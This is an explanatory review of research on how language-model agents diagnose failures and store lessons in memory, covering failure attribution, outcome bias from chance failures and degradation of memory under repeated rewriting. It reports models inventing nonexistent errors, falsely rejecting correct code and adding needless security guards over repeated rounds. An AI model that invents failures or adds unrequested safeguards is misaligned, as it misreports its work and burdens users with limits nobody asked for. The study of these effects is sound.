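In practice, agents receive the same sort of prompt as the standard one, which arguably misled the models. A person whose manager says that something went wrong will probably find something too. Dixit and colleagues, for example, told the model in their reflection prompt that it had been unsuccessful, which was true only if whoever judged the run was right. Whenever a judge like the one in ReasoningBank marks a success as a failure, the next model has to explain a failure that didn't happen.

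Models have also reported nonexistent errors outside games, when reviewing code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examined cases in which five models had rejected correct programs. In 48% of the 4,190 explanations, the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input on which the program would fail.

Experiments on invented failures can also be flawed. In an earlier test by Wang and colleagues, models appeared to add needless security defenses in 59 of 60 runs. But some of the supposedly harmless text contained real attacks, and some of the rest looked suspicious because the researchers had attributed it to the wrong tool. After they fixed both problems, models added defenses in 12 of 60 runs with text containing security words and in 9 of 60 with ordinary text, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

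### Why an invented fix stays

Wang and colleagues then let the models propose guards over four rounds. A program scored each set of guards by the share of games without a failure and accepted any proposal that didn't lower the score. Accepted guards were permanent. With all moves legal, the score was 12 out of 12 both before and after a useless guard was added. Removing the guard wouldn't have changed the score, so scoring could never justify removing it.

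The useless guard was present in 1 of 60 loops after the first round, then in 8, 10 and 11 after the next three, even though the instructions no longer presupposed failures and every prompt displayed the perfect score. The three conditions therefore hold only for single proposals. Wang and colleagues think that being asked each round what to add put enough pressure on some models to produce the guard. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each added it in 5 of their 12 loops, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash had never invented a failure in the single-proposal tests.

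If a useless guard has a chance *q* of entering in each round, the chance that it is present after *k* rounds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. The measured average was about 5% per round, which gives 19% after four rounds and 64% after twenty. The 64% figure is probably too high, since most of the guards entered in the second round and few entered later.

A stricter rule accepted only proposals that raised the score. This stopped the useless guard when a model proposed it alone. But on games with some real failures, 2 of 60 loops accepted the guard in a bundle with two useful ones, because the bundle raised the score from 8 to 12. Another rule required the model to cite a game whose failure the guard would remove, and the checker then confirmed the failure. Under this rule, no loop adopted the useless guard, and all 60 adopted both useful ones.

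The researchers chose this permanence, and many real systems do delete things. In a related test, they asked models to re-examine a set of components that included useless ones, without giving them any new information. The models removed the useless components 88% of the time, which is some evidence against the idea that errors stay in a store until outside information arrives. But when the researchers supplied a list that wrongly described a useful component as worthless, the models removed it 96% of the time, so the safety of a second look depends on the information that comes with it.

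### Finding the step that caused a failure

The tomato and the castling guard are easy to recognize as errors. A model can also interpret the task correctly and correctly classify the run as a failure, but attribute the failure to the wrong step. Researchers call the search for the responsible step "failure attribution." A common test of it is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of agents in which human annotators marked the earliest error that led to each failure.

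Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and three of Anthropic's Claude models on part of this set. The models identified the marked step in 43% to 52% of short logs, which averaged nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of long logs, which averaged 29. Guessing would give roughly 11% and 3%. The percentages suggest that there were only 28 long logs, in which case the best and worst models differ by just four of them. The models were better at identifying the agent responsible. On the long logs, Claude Opus 5 identified the correct agent in 82% of cases but the exact step in only 36%.

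These scores depend on the annotators' labels, which there are good reasons to doubt. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who marked faulty steps independently disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might fault an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another considers that order acceptable. *DoVer* (2025) points out that a long run can also contain several separate attempts, each with its own fatal mistake. *Rethinking Failure Attribution* concludes that tests with a single right answer make models look worse than they are.

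Other labels can make models look better at diagnosing failures. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step, without reading the log, was right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined. In most of the failures in their own simulated customer-service runs, the agent gave up too early, and the label marks the point where it stopped. They replayed all 596 failures to look for an action that had made success impossible, and found one in only 66. For the other 530, there is no real answer to which step caused the failure, but a model that has to write a reflection will probably give one anyway.

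Models find more of the marked steps when the log is more complete. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs with everything each agent had received and produced. Their best method found the marked step in 30% of cases with the full logs, but in only 17% without the inputs and the description of the system. Letting the method rerun the system from a suspected step raised accuracy to 33%. In all these tests, the model had the correct answer to the original task, which an agent reflecting on its own work often lacks. Without that answer, accuracy with the full logs was 26%.

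Someone reading a complete log can still blame the wrong step, because the most visible trouble often comes well after the mistake. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page and spent the following steps trying to recover. Those later steps look worse than one plausible click, so a method that judges each step separately tends to blame one of them. The paper's method passes some of the suspicion about a later step back to the earlier steps it relied on. On the short Who&When logs, it was right 48% of the time, compared with 40% for the best alternative using the same model.

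A diagnosis has to explain a failure as well as locate it. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and the open model Qwen3-32B on 1,821 stored runs from six kinds of task, including ALFWorld. Both models recognized that a run had gone wrong about 94% of the time. However, the researchers had selected runs for their failures, so a model that always reported a failure would also have scored well. The models noticed the failure, located it and explained it correctly in fewer than 30% of the runs.

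The same study checked whether agents later avoided the mistake. For errors confined to a single step, they avoided it in 48.5% of cases when the model had passed all three tests, and in 37.3% of the rest. Locating the error did not help by itself. When the model found the right place but gave the wrong explanation, agents avoided the mistake only about 21% of the time, as calculated from the published figures. These are correlations, and some mistakes may be both harder to explain and harder to avoid. But a reflection that quotes the correct line of the log and then explains it wrongly may be more misleading than one that is vague throughout.

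A proposed cause can also be tested by experiment. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a model explain failures and then build new tasks with the same suspected trigger in a different setting. For example, if an agent totaled a spreadsheet but stopped without saving the report, a new task might ask for a saved report from a database. Of the 119 explanations they tested, 20 had the same error come back in at least two-thirds of the new tasks, and 48 never had it come back. For the rest, the results were weak or there were too few new tasks to judge. An explanation whose error never returns can still be right about the original run. The invoice agent could be tested the same way by having it export several other large tables. If those exports worked, nobody should keep "CSV export fails on large tables" as a rule.

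## Lessons drawn from bad luck

An accurate record of a failure can still be a poor guide to future decisions, because a good decision sometimes fails by chance. The invoice agent called a sensible tool, but the call timed out because the server was briefly busy. That timeout is very weak evidence about whether to use the tool next time.

People also show outcome bias, which means that a decision's result affects how they rate the decision even when it adds nothing to what the decision-maker could have known. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind medical decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that relieves pain and adds five years to life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when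 the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and found a larger effect. Even people who said outcomes shouldn't count gave lower ratings after a death. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, found similar results, with average ratings of 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a failure.

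Hindsight bias is a related error in which people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported it in 1975. FORRT's replication database entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of his original experiment and two failed ones, though many other experiments have found the bias. Baron and Hershey kept the bias out of their study as far as they could by stating the 8% risk in both versions.

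### A good tool that fails once

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether chance results affect the lessons an agent draws and, through them, its next decision. The study used 256 made-up office tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices. Each task came with two tools that did the same job at the same cost, and a log of the last 180 to 365 runs of each. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. In one example, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240.

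For each task, Nakayashiki scripted a run in which an agent read the log, chose the better tool and got a temporary error, such as a message that a server was unavailable. In a second version of the script, the same call succeeded. Nakayashiki had assigned the outcome, so it was not evidence of whether the choice was good. A model then wrote a lesson from the run, following ReasoningBank's instructions with small changes. These instructions are different for successes and failures.

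A fresh session of the same model then had to name the tool it would call first in the next run. Its input contained the full log, the result of the previous run and one note, which was either a lesson or an irrelevant fact about the task. Unlike many real agents, this reader could check the lesson against the log. The table shows how often readers chose the worse tool, averaged over eleven models.

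| Note in the reader's input | Better tool had just failed | Better tool had just succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson written from the failure | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Lesson written from the success | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Nakayashiki had published the main calculation before running the study:

effect = (*Y*[failure, lesson] − *Y*[success, lesson]) − (*Y*[failure, irrelevant] − *Y*[success, irrelevant])

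*Y* is the share of readers who chose the worse tool. In the square brackets, the first word is the result of the previous run and the second is the kind of note, where "lesson" means the lesson written from that result. The first difference is how much a failure changes *Y* when the reader also has the lesson about it. The second is how much a failure changes *Y* by itself, and subtracting it leaves the part of the change that depends on the lesson. The figures in the table give (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points, or +0.112, with a 95% interval from 0.097 to 0.126.

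The lesson and the reported failure had to appear together to have much effect. When the better tool had just succeeded, the lesson from a failure made almost no difference. No reader received a note that repeated the failure without giving advice, so the study can't show whether the advice mattered or whether mentioning the failure twice would have been enough.

The effect differed widely between models. Six met Nakayashiki's test for carrying chance into the next decision: Qwen 3.8 Max (+0.352), DeepSeek V4 Pro (+0.277), Mistral Large 4 (+0.166), Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 (both +0.125), and Grok 4.7 (+0.105). For the other five, the data ruled out an effect as large as 0.10. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the conditions used in the formula. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna did so in 13 and 8 of 256 tasks after a lesson from a failure,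 so for them the effect was small but probably not zero. Each model read only its own lessons, so a model with no effect might write better lessons, read them more critically, or both.

The published examples suggest how a lesson can mislead. After an error, Qwen 3.8 Max advised trying the other backup tool "in the same run". That is reasonable advice partway through a failed run, but the agent that read it applied it to the first call of a new run and chose a tool that had succeeded in 196 of 365 runs over one that had succeeded in 309. Grok 4.7 went further and wrote that "historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check". Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that one failure "is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and recommended keeping the tool.

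Good luck had much less effect than bad luck. Nakayashiki also scripted runs in which the agent chose the worse tool and happened to succeed. Readers given the lesson from these runs chose that tool in 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for readers given the irrelevant fact. ReasoningBank's instructions may explain part of the gap between good and bad luck. After a failure, the model is instructed to work out why the run failed and to prefer "recovery procedures", which presupposes that something needs fixing. A similar presupposition helped produce the invented rules in the board-game experiment. The scripts may also have contributed to the gap, because the agent gave a reason when it chose the better tool and none when it chose the worse one.

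### When one failure is a reason to switch

A person whose usual train has just been canceled might sensibly take the bus, even if the train is normally more reliable. An agent could similarly avoid a tool that has just failed, because the failure may be a sign of an ongoing outage. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the agent knows about how failures happen.

Suppose first that every run is independent, so one failure doesn't make the next more likely. If the reader starts out treating every success rate as equally likely, then after *s* successes in *n* runs the estimated chance that the next run succeeds is

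(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

For the tool with 202 successes in 240 runs, the estimate is 203 ÷ 242, or 83.9%. After one more failure, it is 203 ÷ 243, or 83.5%. The estimate for the other tool is 146 ÷ 242, or 60.3%. The failure narrows a gap of more than 23 percentage points by less than half a point. The first tool would have to fail 95 times in a row before its estimate fell below the other's.

Now suppose that a fraction *f* of the better tool's failures come from outages that last into the next run. Right after a failure, the chance that the tool is still down is *f*. Outside outages it must succeed slightly more than 84% of the time to reach 84% overall, so the chance that the next run succeeds is

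(1 − *f*) × 0.84 ÷ (1 − 0.16*f*)

This falls below 60% once *f* exceeds about 0.32, so switching makes sense if roughly a third or more of the tool's failures come from lasting outages. That is a strong assumption about a log described as "stable for months", but a list of totals can't rule it out.

Baron and Hershey make the same distinction with playing cards. A person who draws cards from an unfamiliar deck learns something about how many red ones it contains, but learns nothing new by drawing from an ordinary deck and putting each card back.

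Nakayashiki anticipated the objection and added a sentence to half of the logs, stating that there had been no outages and that failures were "independent one-off events". Choosing the worse tool was clearly an error in these tasks, and the effect was +0.042. In the other half, the logs contained only the totals, and the effect was +0.181. Most of the average therefore comes from tasks in which switching was at least defensible. The Qwen example comes from the half with the extra sentence, and its reader mentioned that failures were independent while explaining why it was switching.

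The objection doesn't explain the whole effect in the other half either. Readers given an irrelevant fact saw the same log and the same failure, and they almost never switched. If they suspected an outage, that rarely changed their choice. Some readers given the lesson did switch, even though its author had seen only that one run and the same log.

The readers weren't told that the lesson was based on the failure already in their input. Their instructions said only that the notes came from earlier runs of the task, so a reader could reasonably have treated the advice as drawing on more than that one failure. Telling readers where the lesson came from might reduce the effect, since they would then have no reason to count the same failure twice, but Nakayashiki didn't test this.

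### Asking for a better lesson

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the writing instructions. One added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, not to treat a single outcome as evidence, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. This lowered the share of worse choices after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%.

The other version replaced the separate instructions for successes and failures with a single neutral set. It also told the model to say so if nothing about the task needed to change. The share fell to 3.1%. Because this version changed two things at once, the study can't show which of them helped.

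The table gives the results for the six models that carried chance into the next decision.

| Model | Original instructions | Added advice on judging decisions | Neutral instructions | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
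| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

The added advice clearly helped three of the six models, and the neutral instructions helped five. Neither made a reliable difference to Mistral Large 4. In one case, even with the added advice, its output directed future agents to try another tool immediately, "even if the first tool has higher historical reliability".

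All of these tests used failures caused by chance. A model that never learned from any failure would have got a perfect score, so the results can't distinguish better judgment from a general reluctance to change. If a tool had actually broken, the neutral instructions might have kept the agent using it. A useful follow-up would mix chance failures with real breakdowns and measure how often the agent abandons a working tool and how often it keeps using a broken one.

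### Keeping several explanations

Even a carefully written lesson usually records only one conclusion. In *Belief Memory*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose storing competing explanations side by side, each with a score between 0 and 1. In their example, which is much like the invoice agent's case, an ordinary system stores "API X failed" after several timeouts, although the service might only be limiting requests temporarily. If the system also stores that second explanation, the agent has a reason to try again.

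A model reads each new observation, lists the conclusions it supports and gives each a strength. For a new conclusion, software moves any strength below 0.7 up to 0.7 and any above 0.9 down to 0.9. When later evidence supports a stored conclusion, its score *p* rises according to a rule called noisy-OR:

new *p* = 1 − (1 − *p*) × (1 − strength of the new evidence)

The score can't go above 0.99. If an observation supports a rival conclusion instead, the old conclusion's score drops to 0.25. When the agent retrieves the record, it gets up to four conclusions with their scores.

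Here is how the rules would work for three timeouts of the invoice agent's export tool, with invented strengths:

| Observation | "The server was busy" | "The tool is broken" |
|---|---|---|
| First timeout: strengths of 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Second timeout: strength of 0.5 for "busy" | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Third timeout: strength of 0.5 for "broken" | 0.25 | 0.625 |

In the second row, the score for "busy" is 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. The example also shows three problems. The minimum score turned a weak guess of 0.3 into 0.7. After the first timeout, the two scores add up to 1.4, so they can't be probabilities of mutually exclusive explanations. The third timeout reversed the ranking only because the model interpreted it differently. By the same rule, a single failure could cut a well-supported belief that a tool works from 0.99 to 0.25, whereas the calculation for independent runs changed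 the estimate by less than half a percentage point.

Noisy-OR also lets weak evidence accumulate. Starting from 0.7, ten observations with a strength of only 0.3 raise the score to the maximum of 0.99, even if each would have been just as likely under another explanation. A Bayesian update would compare how well each explanation predicts the observation, so evidence that fits both equally well would favor neither. Liao and colleagues describe the stored numbers as confidence scores rather than calibrated probabilities, so a conclusion with a score of 0.8 won't necessarily be right 80% of the time.

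Keeping the alternatives improved results in their tests. In ALFWorld, the simulated home, the agent completed 59.9% of tasks, compared with 54.0% for the best rival memory system and 22.4% without memory. Success fell to 28.7% when the researchers kept only the most likely conclusion for each subject, and to 51.8% when they kept all the conclusions but hid the scores. Most of the benefit in this test therefore came from having the alternatives. The scores mattered more on questions about long conversations, where hiding them lowered a measure of overlap with the right answers from 42.4 to 28.5.

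The 59.9% came from a store built with half the available material. Using all of it raised success in familiar rooms from 58.6% to 63.6% but lowered success in new rooms from 61.2% to 53.8%, slightly below the rival's 54.5%. The researchers also built the store from expert demonstrations before testing began, so these results don't show how the method handles an agent's own failures.

A separate test comes closer to that problem. The researchers selected 102 cases in which a wrong conclusion ranked highly and the right one didn't appear among the retrieved records. They updated each record ten times with a random mix of correct and misleading observations. Belief Memory moved the right conclusion above the wrong one nearly twice as often as a system that stored a single conclusion. But the researchers supplied the correct observations, which an agent that avoids the tool wouldn't collect.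 They also didn't test whether seeing the alternatives would persuade an agent to try the tool again.

*Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses probabilities, but to estimate whether a stored memory will help with the current task. The paper points out that ranking memories by simple success rate puts one that helped in its only attempt above one that helped 97 times in 100. If every success rate is equally likely at the start, as in the calculation for the two tools, the estimates are 2 ÷ 3, or 67%, for the first memory and 98 ÷ 102, or 96%, for the second. In the paper's system, a small trained model predicts both the estimate and its uncertainty from the task and the text of the memory.

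The system then picks memories partly at random, which gives little-tested ones more chances to be tried. This could help with the problem of untested advice, since one unlucky result doesn't automatically remove a memory from use. To find out which memory helped, the system leaves out each one in turn and compares the new result with the original. Any one comparison can still depend on luck, but the errors should partly cancel out over many tasks.

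Across five sets of reasoning and programming problems, the system averaged 53.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 48.2% without memory and 49.5% for the best alternative. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, it averaged 54.6%, compared with 48.6% without memory and 52.1% for the best alternative.

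## Useful experience rewritten into bad advice

A lesson can be sound when a model first writes it and still go bad later, because many systems have a model rewrite the stored lessons whenever new runs come in. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Agentic Context Engineering, saw a single rewrite shrink an entire store to almost nothing on AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for tasks such as email and payments. They called this "context collapse". They also describe a milder problem, "brevity bias", in which repeated rewriting makes instructions increasingly generic, such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected".

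When a memory store loses almost everything in one step, the loss is easy to notice. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied slower damage, which can leave a store full of plausible advice that makes the agent perform worse.

### Nineteen puzzles the model could already solve

Their main experiment used puzzles based on ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver sees pairs of colored grids and has to find the rule that turns each input into its output. The solver, GPT-5.4, had to write the rule as a short program. Each puzzle combined one of six ways to select shapes, such as choosing the largest or those inside a frame, with one of seven things to do to them, such as recoloring or mirroring. The researchers generated the puzzles, so they had a correct program for each one.

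They compared two ways of consolidating the same material. In one-pass consolidation, a model reads all the solved puzzles together, then writes the memory. In streamed consolidation, it updates the memory after each puzzle or small batch, so each update builds on the last. Working agents mostly have to use streamed consolidation, since their experience arrives a little at a time.

The model received the correct program with every puzzle, so any flaws in the resulting memory came from how the model wrote or rewrote it. They could not have come from misdiagnosed failures, unlucky outcomes or a judge mistaking a success for a failure.

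GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 puzzles in one set without memory. After ten rounds of streamed updates on those same puzzles, it solved only 10, or about 53%. With a one-pass memory, it solved 18. (The abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles the model failed, but in the body of the paper this is the share it solved.)

The perfect starting score probably exaggerates the damage. A model may solve a puzzle on some attempts and not on others, so a set of puzzles it happened to solve overstates its normal ability. When the researchers repeated the experiment ten times, the model averaged 70.0% with the one-pass memory and 55.8% with the streamed one, a gap of 14 percentage points, compared with 42 in the original run.

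They also ran a larger test on 33 puzzles, all of which the model could solve at least half the time without memory.

| Memory | Average share solved | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one round of updates | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The way the researchers chose the puzzles still raises the score in the top row, but it doesn't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%, because the model had a memory in both cases. After one round, the average had barely changed, but the last column shows that the model never solved 11 of the puzzles. It must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time, so the memory seems to have helped with some puzzles and kept the model from solving others.

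### More experience, worse results

The same pattern appeared in WebShop, a simulated online store. Zhang and colleagues used Agent Workflow Memory, the system that turns past runs into reusable routines. The agent scored 0.64 with routines drawn from 8 runs, but 0.20 with routines from 128 runs, the same as with no memory. Agents given the runs themselves did not show this decline.

A better model, or one with more control over its memory, might avoid the problem. To test this, the researchers had four newer models work on the puzzles through OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, and let them inspect, revise and delete their own notes.

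| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% (step 32) | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% (step 64) | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% (step 64) | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% (step 128) | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then declined, and by the end only Claude Sonnet 5 still scored higher than it had without memory. Each score comes from 50 puzzles, so GPT-5.5's early gain was a single puzzle. Comparing the final score with the best of several earlier ones would also show some decline even if the scores only fluctuated at random. Random fluctuation is a less convincing explanation for GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose scores each fell by 11 puzzles.

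Seven published memory systems also fell from their best scores in at least one test. One of them, Agentic Context Engineering, was designed to prevent context collapse, but on AppWorld it lost 50 points with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 with Claude Sonnet 5.

Input length, which can also confuse models, doesn't seem to be the cause here. Padding the input with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. An automatic prompt optimizer raised accuracy with a damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3%, and the prompt it selected instructed the model to treat any stored strategy "only as a tentative hint". The strategies hadn't changed, so part of the harm came from how heavily the model relied on them. More cautious wording in the record might have prevented that part.

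### Three ways to spoil a lesson

Zhang and colleagues searched the stores for the errors behind these numbers and identified three mechanisms. In one, the model groups unlike cases together. After ten rounds on the 19 puzzles, which came from all six families, the memory held a single strategy: treat the largest object as a frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever is inside. The researchers then gave the model a new puzzle that only required erasing every object of one color. The model followed the stored strategy, produced an empty grid and got none of the 10 test grids right, whereas it got all 10 right without the memory.

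The model could tell the families apart. When it could keep solved puzzles without merging them, it collected examples from all six families, though only after 568 puzzles. But it kept merging puzzles that didn't belong together when it had to consolidate after every eight.

Rewriting can also remove the conditions under which a rule applies. For the simulated home ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 wrote ten pieces of advice from 768 successful runs, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano then updated them 200 times using more runs. By the end, 21 of the 38 entries contained the instruction to "always illuminate targets with the desklamp", which is useful for only one of the six kinds of task, examining an object under a lamp. The largest of three test models completed 41 of 48 tasks with the original advice, 22 with the final version and 19 without memory. A stronger model might have rewritten the advice more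 carefully, so this case is weaker evidence about the best current systems.

A rule can lose its details even when the evidence stays the same. The researchers had GPT-5-mini rewrite its memory 50 times while showing it the same puzzle, which required recoloring the largest object. The first version included "max size" as an example of what to measure, but by the last version the rule was to find the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", with no mention of size.

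ExpeL keeps a vote count for each rule it stores. In one ExpeL store, the top rule started with 28 votes and gave specific advice on using one object to examine another. After 200 rounds it had 99 votes and began with "Prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which an agent would do anyway. The model had replaced the original rule, but the new one kept its votes. A reader who took the vote count as a measure of confidence would have trusted the vague rule more than the specific one it replaced.

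Even a rule that many runs support can lack a necessary condition. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from IBM's work on agent memory. Under a rule supported by many lessons, an agent reading a long list from an app should keep requesting pages until one contains fewer items than the page limit. This works only if the agent knows the limit. The agent assumed it was 20, but the app sent 5 items at a time, so the agent stopped after the first page and failed a task it had passed without the rule. The researchers rewrote the rule by hand so that the agent would set the limit itself and continue until a page came back empty. They point out that the number of lessons behind a rule measures how often models arrived at it, not whether it is correct.

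The third mechanism is overfitting, in which a lesson matches the examples too closely. When Zhang and colleagues kept supplying puzzles from one family, the model continued to solve those exact puzzles but did much worse on simple variations. In a record from ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, the lesson is to test "unknown substance B" in a circuit before sorting it into a box. The same procedure would work for substance C, but the record mentions only B. The runs behind this record covered many kinds of task, so overly specific lessons can arise even when the tasks vary.

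The invoice agent's final note, "The export tool is unreliable", came from the first two mechanisms. The model had merged a timeout with an unrelated complaint about column headings and dropped the remark about large tables.

### Limiting what the model may change

To find out which part of a streamed update is harmful, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could see or do. In each version, the model updated its memory after each of 400 puzzles before trying new ones. Without memory, it solved 38.6% of the new puzzles.

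| What the model could do at each update | New puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old entries | 43.2% |
| Add entries, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add or delete entries, with the old ones visible | 64.0% |
| Add entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the solved puzzles and programs, with no consolidation | 76.6% |

The table doesn't clearly support the paper's claim that rewriting entries in place is the most damaging step. Banning rewrites gained about 7 points, no more than the usual variation between runs. Hiding the old entries gained another 20. Seeing a flawed entry apparently led the model to write more flawed entries, even when it couldn't edit the original.

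Hiding the old entries is impractical because the model then repeats what it has already written. When it updated its memory after every eight puzzles, the store ended up with almost five times as many entries as when the old ones were visible, and eventually became too long for the model's input. At that batch size, hiding entries also no longer improved accuracy. Deleting entries looks more useful, since it raised accuracy and kept the store small.

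The remaining gap between 70.0% and 76.6% could mean that a model loses some information when it first turns a solved puzzle into a lesson. It could also mean that programs are more helpful than prose. When the solved puzzles were stored in plain language, the model solved 70.4%.

### What this says about failure records

Most of this evidence comes from successful runs or correct solutions, so it applies only indirectly to failure records. Failure records go through the same rewriting, and nothing suggests that models rewrite them more carefully than records of success. But a note about a failure might be shorter, vaguer or easier to contradict than a working program, and the main experiments didn't test whether these differences make it become unreliable faster or slower.

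In one of the smaller tests that included failures, a run of 200 puzzles, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 its successful programs, its failed programs, and the wrong grids the failed ones had produced. They expected the model to use the failures to remove bad strategies, but it turned patterns from the failed programs into new strategies. Two of the five entries in the final memory described a rule for shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes, which none of the puzzles involved. The researchers traced the rule to a line of code that erased the leftmost cell of a row and kept appearing in the failed programs. The model had apparently taken a repeated mistake for a deliberate method. This is only one run, but it shows that a failure can turn into a recommendation during consolidation, even when the input clearly marks it as a failure.

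The ScienceWorld memory also came from both good and bad runs, each with a report on how well the agent had done. Many of its entries are warnings, such as one against reconnecting wires that are already connected. The agent's average test score fell from 7.5 after the first round of consolidation to −7.7 after the tenth and −8.7 after the twentieth. The scores don't show whether the warnings or the positive advice did more damage.

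### Why not keep everything?

An agent that works every day keeps producing logs, but a model can read only a limited amount at once. Duplicates are a problem even before space runs out. Jayaram and colleagues found that an agent could learn the same lesson about reading long lists from five tasks and store a separate note each time. A search that returns the five best matches might then return five versions of that lesson.

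Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, measured how much information rewriting can preserve when memory is limited. Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation, about 1.3 million tokens, with a memory that could hold at most 117,000 tokens by the end. In one condition, the memory kept the most recent messages that fit. In the other, the model updated and merged its notes every night. The model then answered 84 questions about what users had told it. It recalled 14% with the recent messages and 76% with the rewritten notes. On questions that required facts from several conversations, it scored 0% with the recent messages and 71% with the notes.

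This is strong evidence that selective notes beat a short stretch of recent history. It doesn't show that they beat a complete archive with a good search tool, because the agent without rewriting lost all its older messages. The test also covered only one model and three conversation histories, and its questions were about facts, such as a user's preferences, rather than lessons from failures. Recall was no worse for facts from the first days than for recent ones, so ten nights of rewriting by a strong model didn't visibly degrade the older facts. But Zhang and colleagues saw some of their largest losses after hundreds of updates.

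Rewriting can also filter out some errors. When Zou inserted passages from *Moby-Dick* into the conversations, the model usually recognized that they didn't belong and left them out of its notes. It was much worse at catching plausible mistakes. With wrong details in 40% of the messages, recall fell from 76% to 60%. When one message contained the wrong detail and another still had the right one, the agent answered correctly 40% of the time, compared with 75% without the errors. A false diagnosis of a failed run resembles a plausible wrong detail, so rewriting probably won't remove it.

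How much a model merges its lessons also matters. The IBM system combines two lessons only if following one would be the same as following the other, and it records how many lessons went into each guideline. This turned 290 lessons, 62 of them from failed runs, into 191 guidelines. With all 191, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 89.3% of a set of AppWorld tasks, compared with 79.8% without memory. When the researchers had instead asked the model for a small set of rules, it wrote twelve that "read well" but raised the score to only 82.7%. Three-quarters of the 191 guidelines came from a single lesson each, and a short summary tends to leave those out.

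A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, couldn't make full use of such a long list. It completed 39.9% of the tasks without memory, 51.2% with all 199 of its guidelines and 55.4% with about 29 that software selected for each task. The software chooses guidelines partly by how closely their original task resembles the current one, so it needs a record of where each guideline came from. An early version of the IBM software silently dropped some of this information during consolidation, and the loss wouldn't have been visible in the text of the guidelines.

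### Keeping the original runs

One remedy is to leave past runs unmerged and show them to the agent as examples. Zhang and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld with GPT-5.4-mini, repeating the experiment four times. The agent completed 52% of tasks without memory, 91% with all the past runs in its input, and between 57% and 75% with three systems that distill runs into general advice. On AppWorld, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better with Agentic Context Engineering (74%) than with any selection of past runs (at most 70%).

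A model had already summarized each of the "raw" runs in these comparisons. The results are therefore stronger evidence for keeping runs separate than for keeping the full logs. They also don't solve the problem of space.

A compromise is to consolidate old material but keep the originals. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent called Hippocam that does this. As its history grows, a model replaces older messages with summaries, then combines those summaries into broader ones. Each summary links to the messages it replaced, so the agent can open it one level at a time to read the details.

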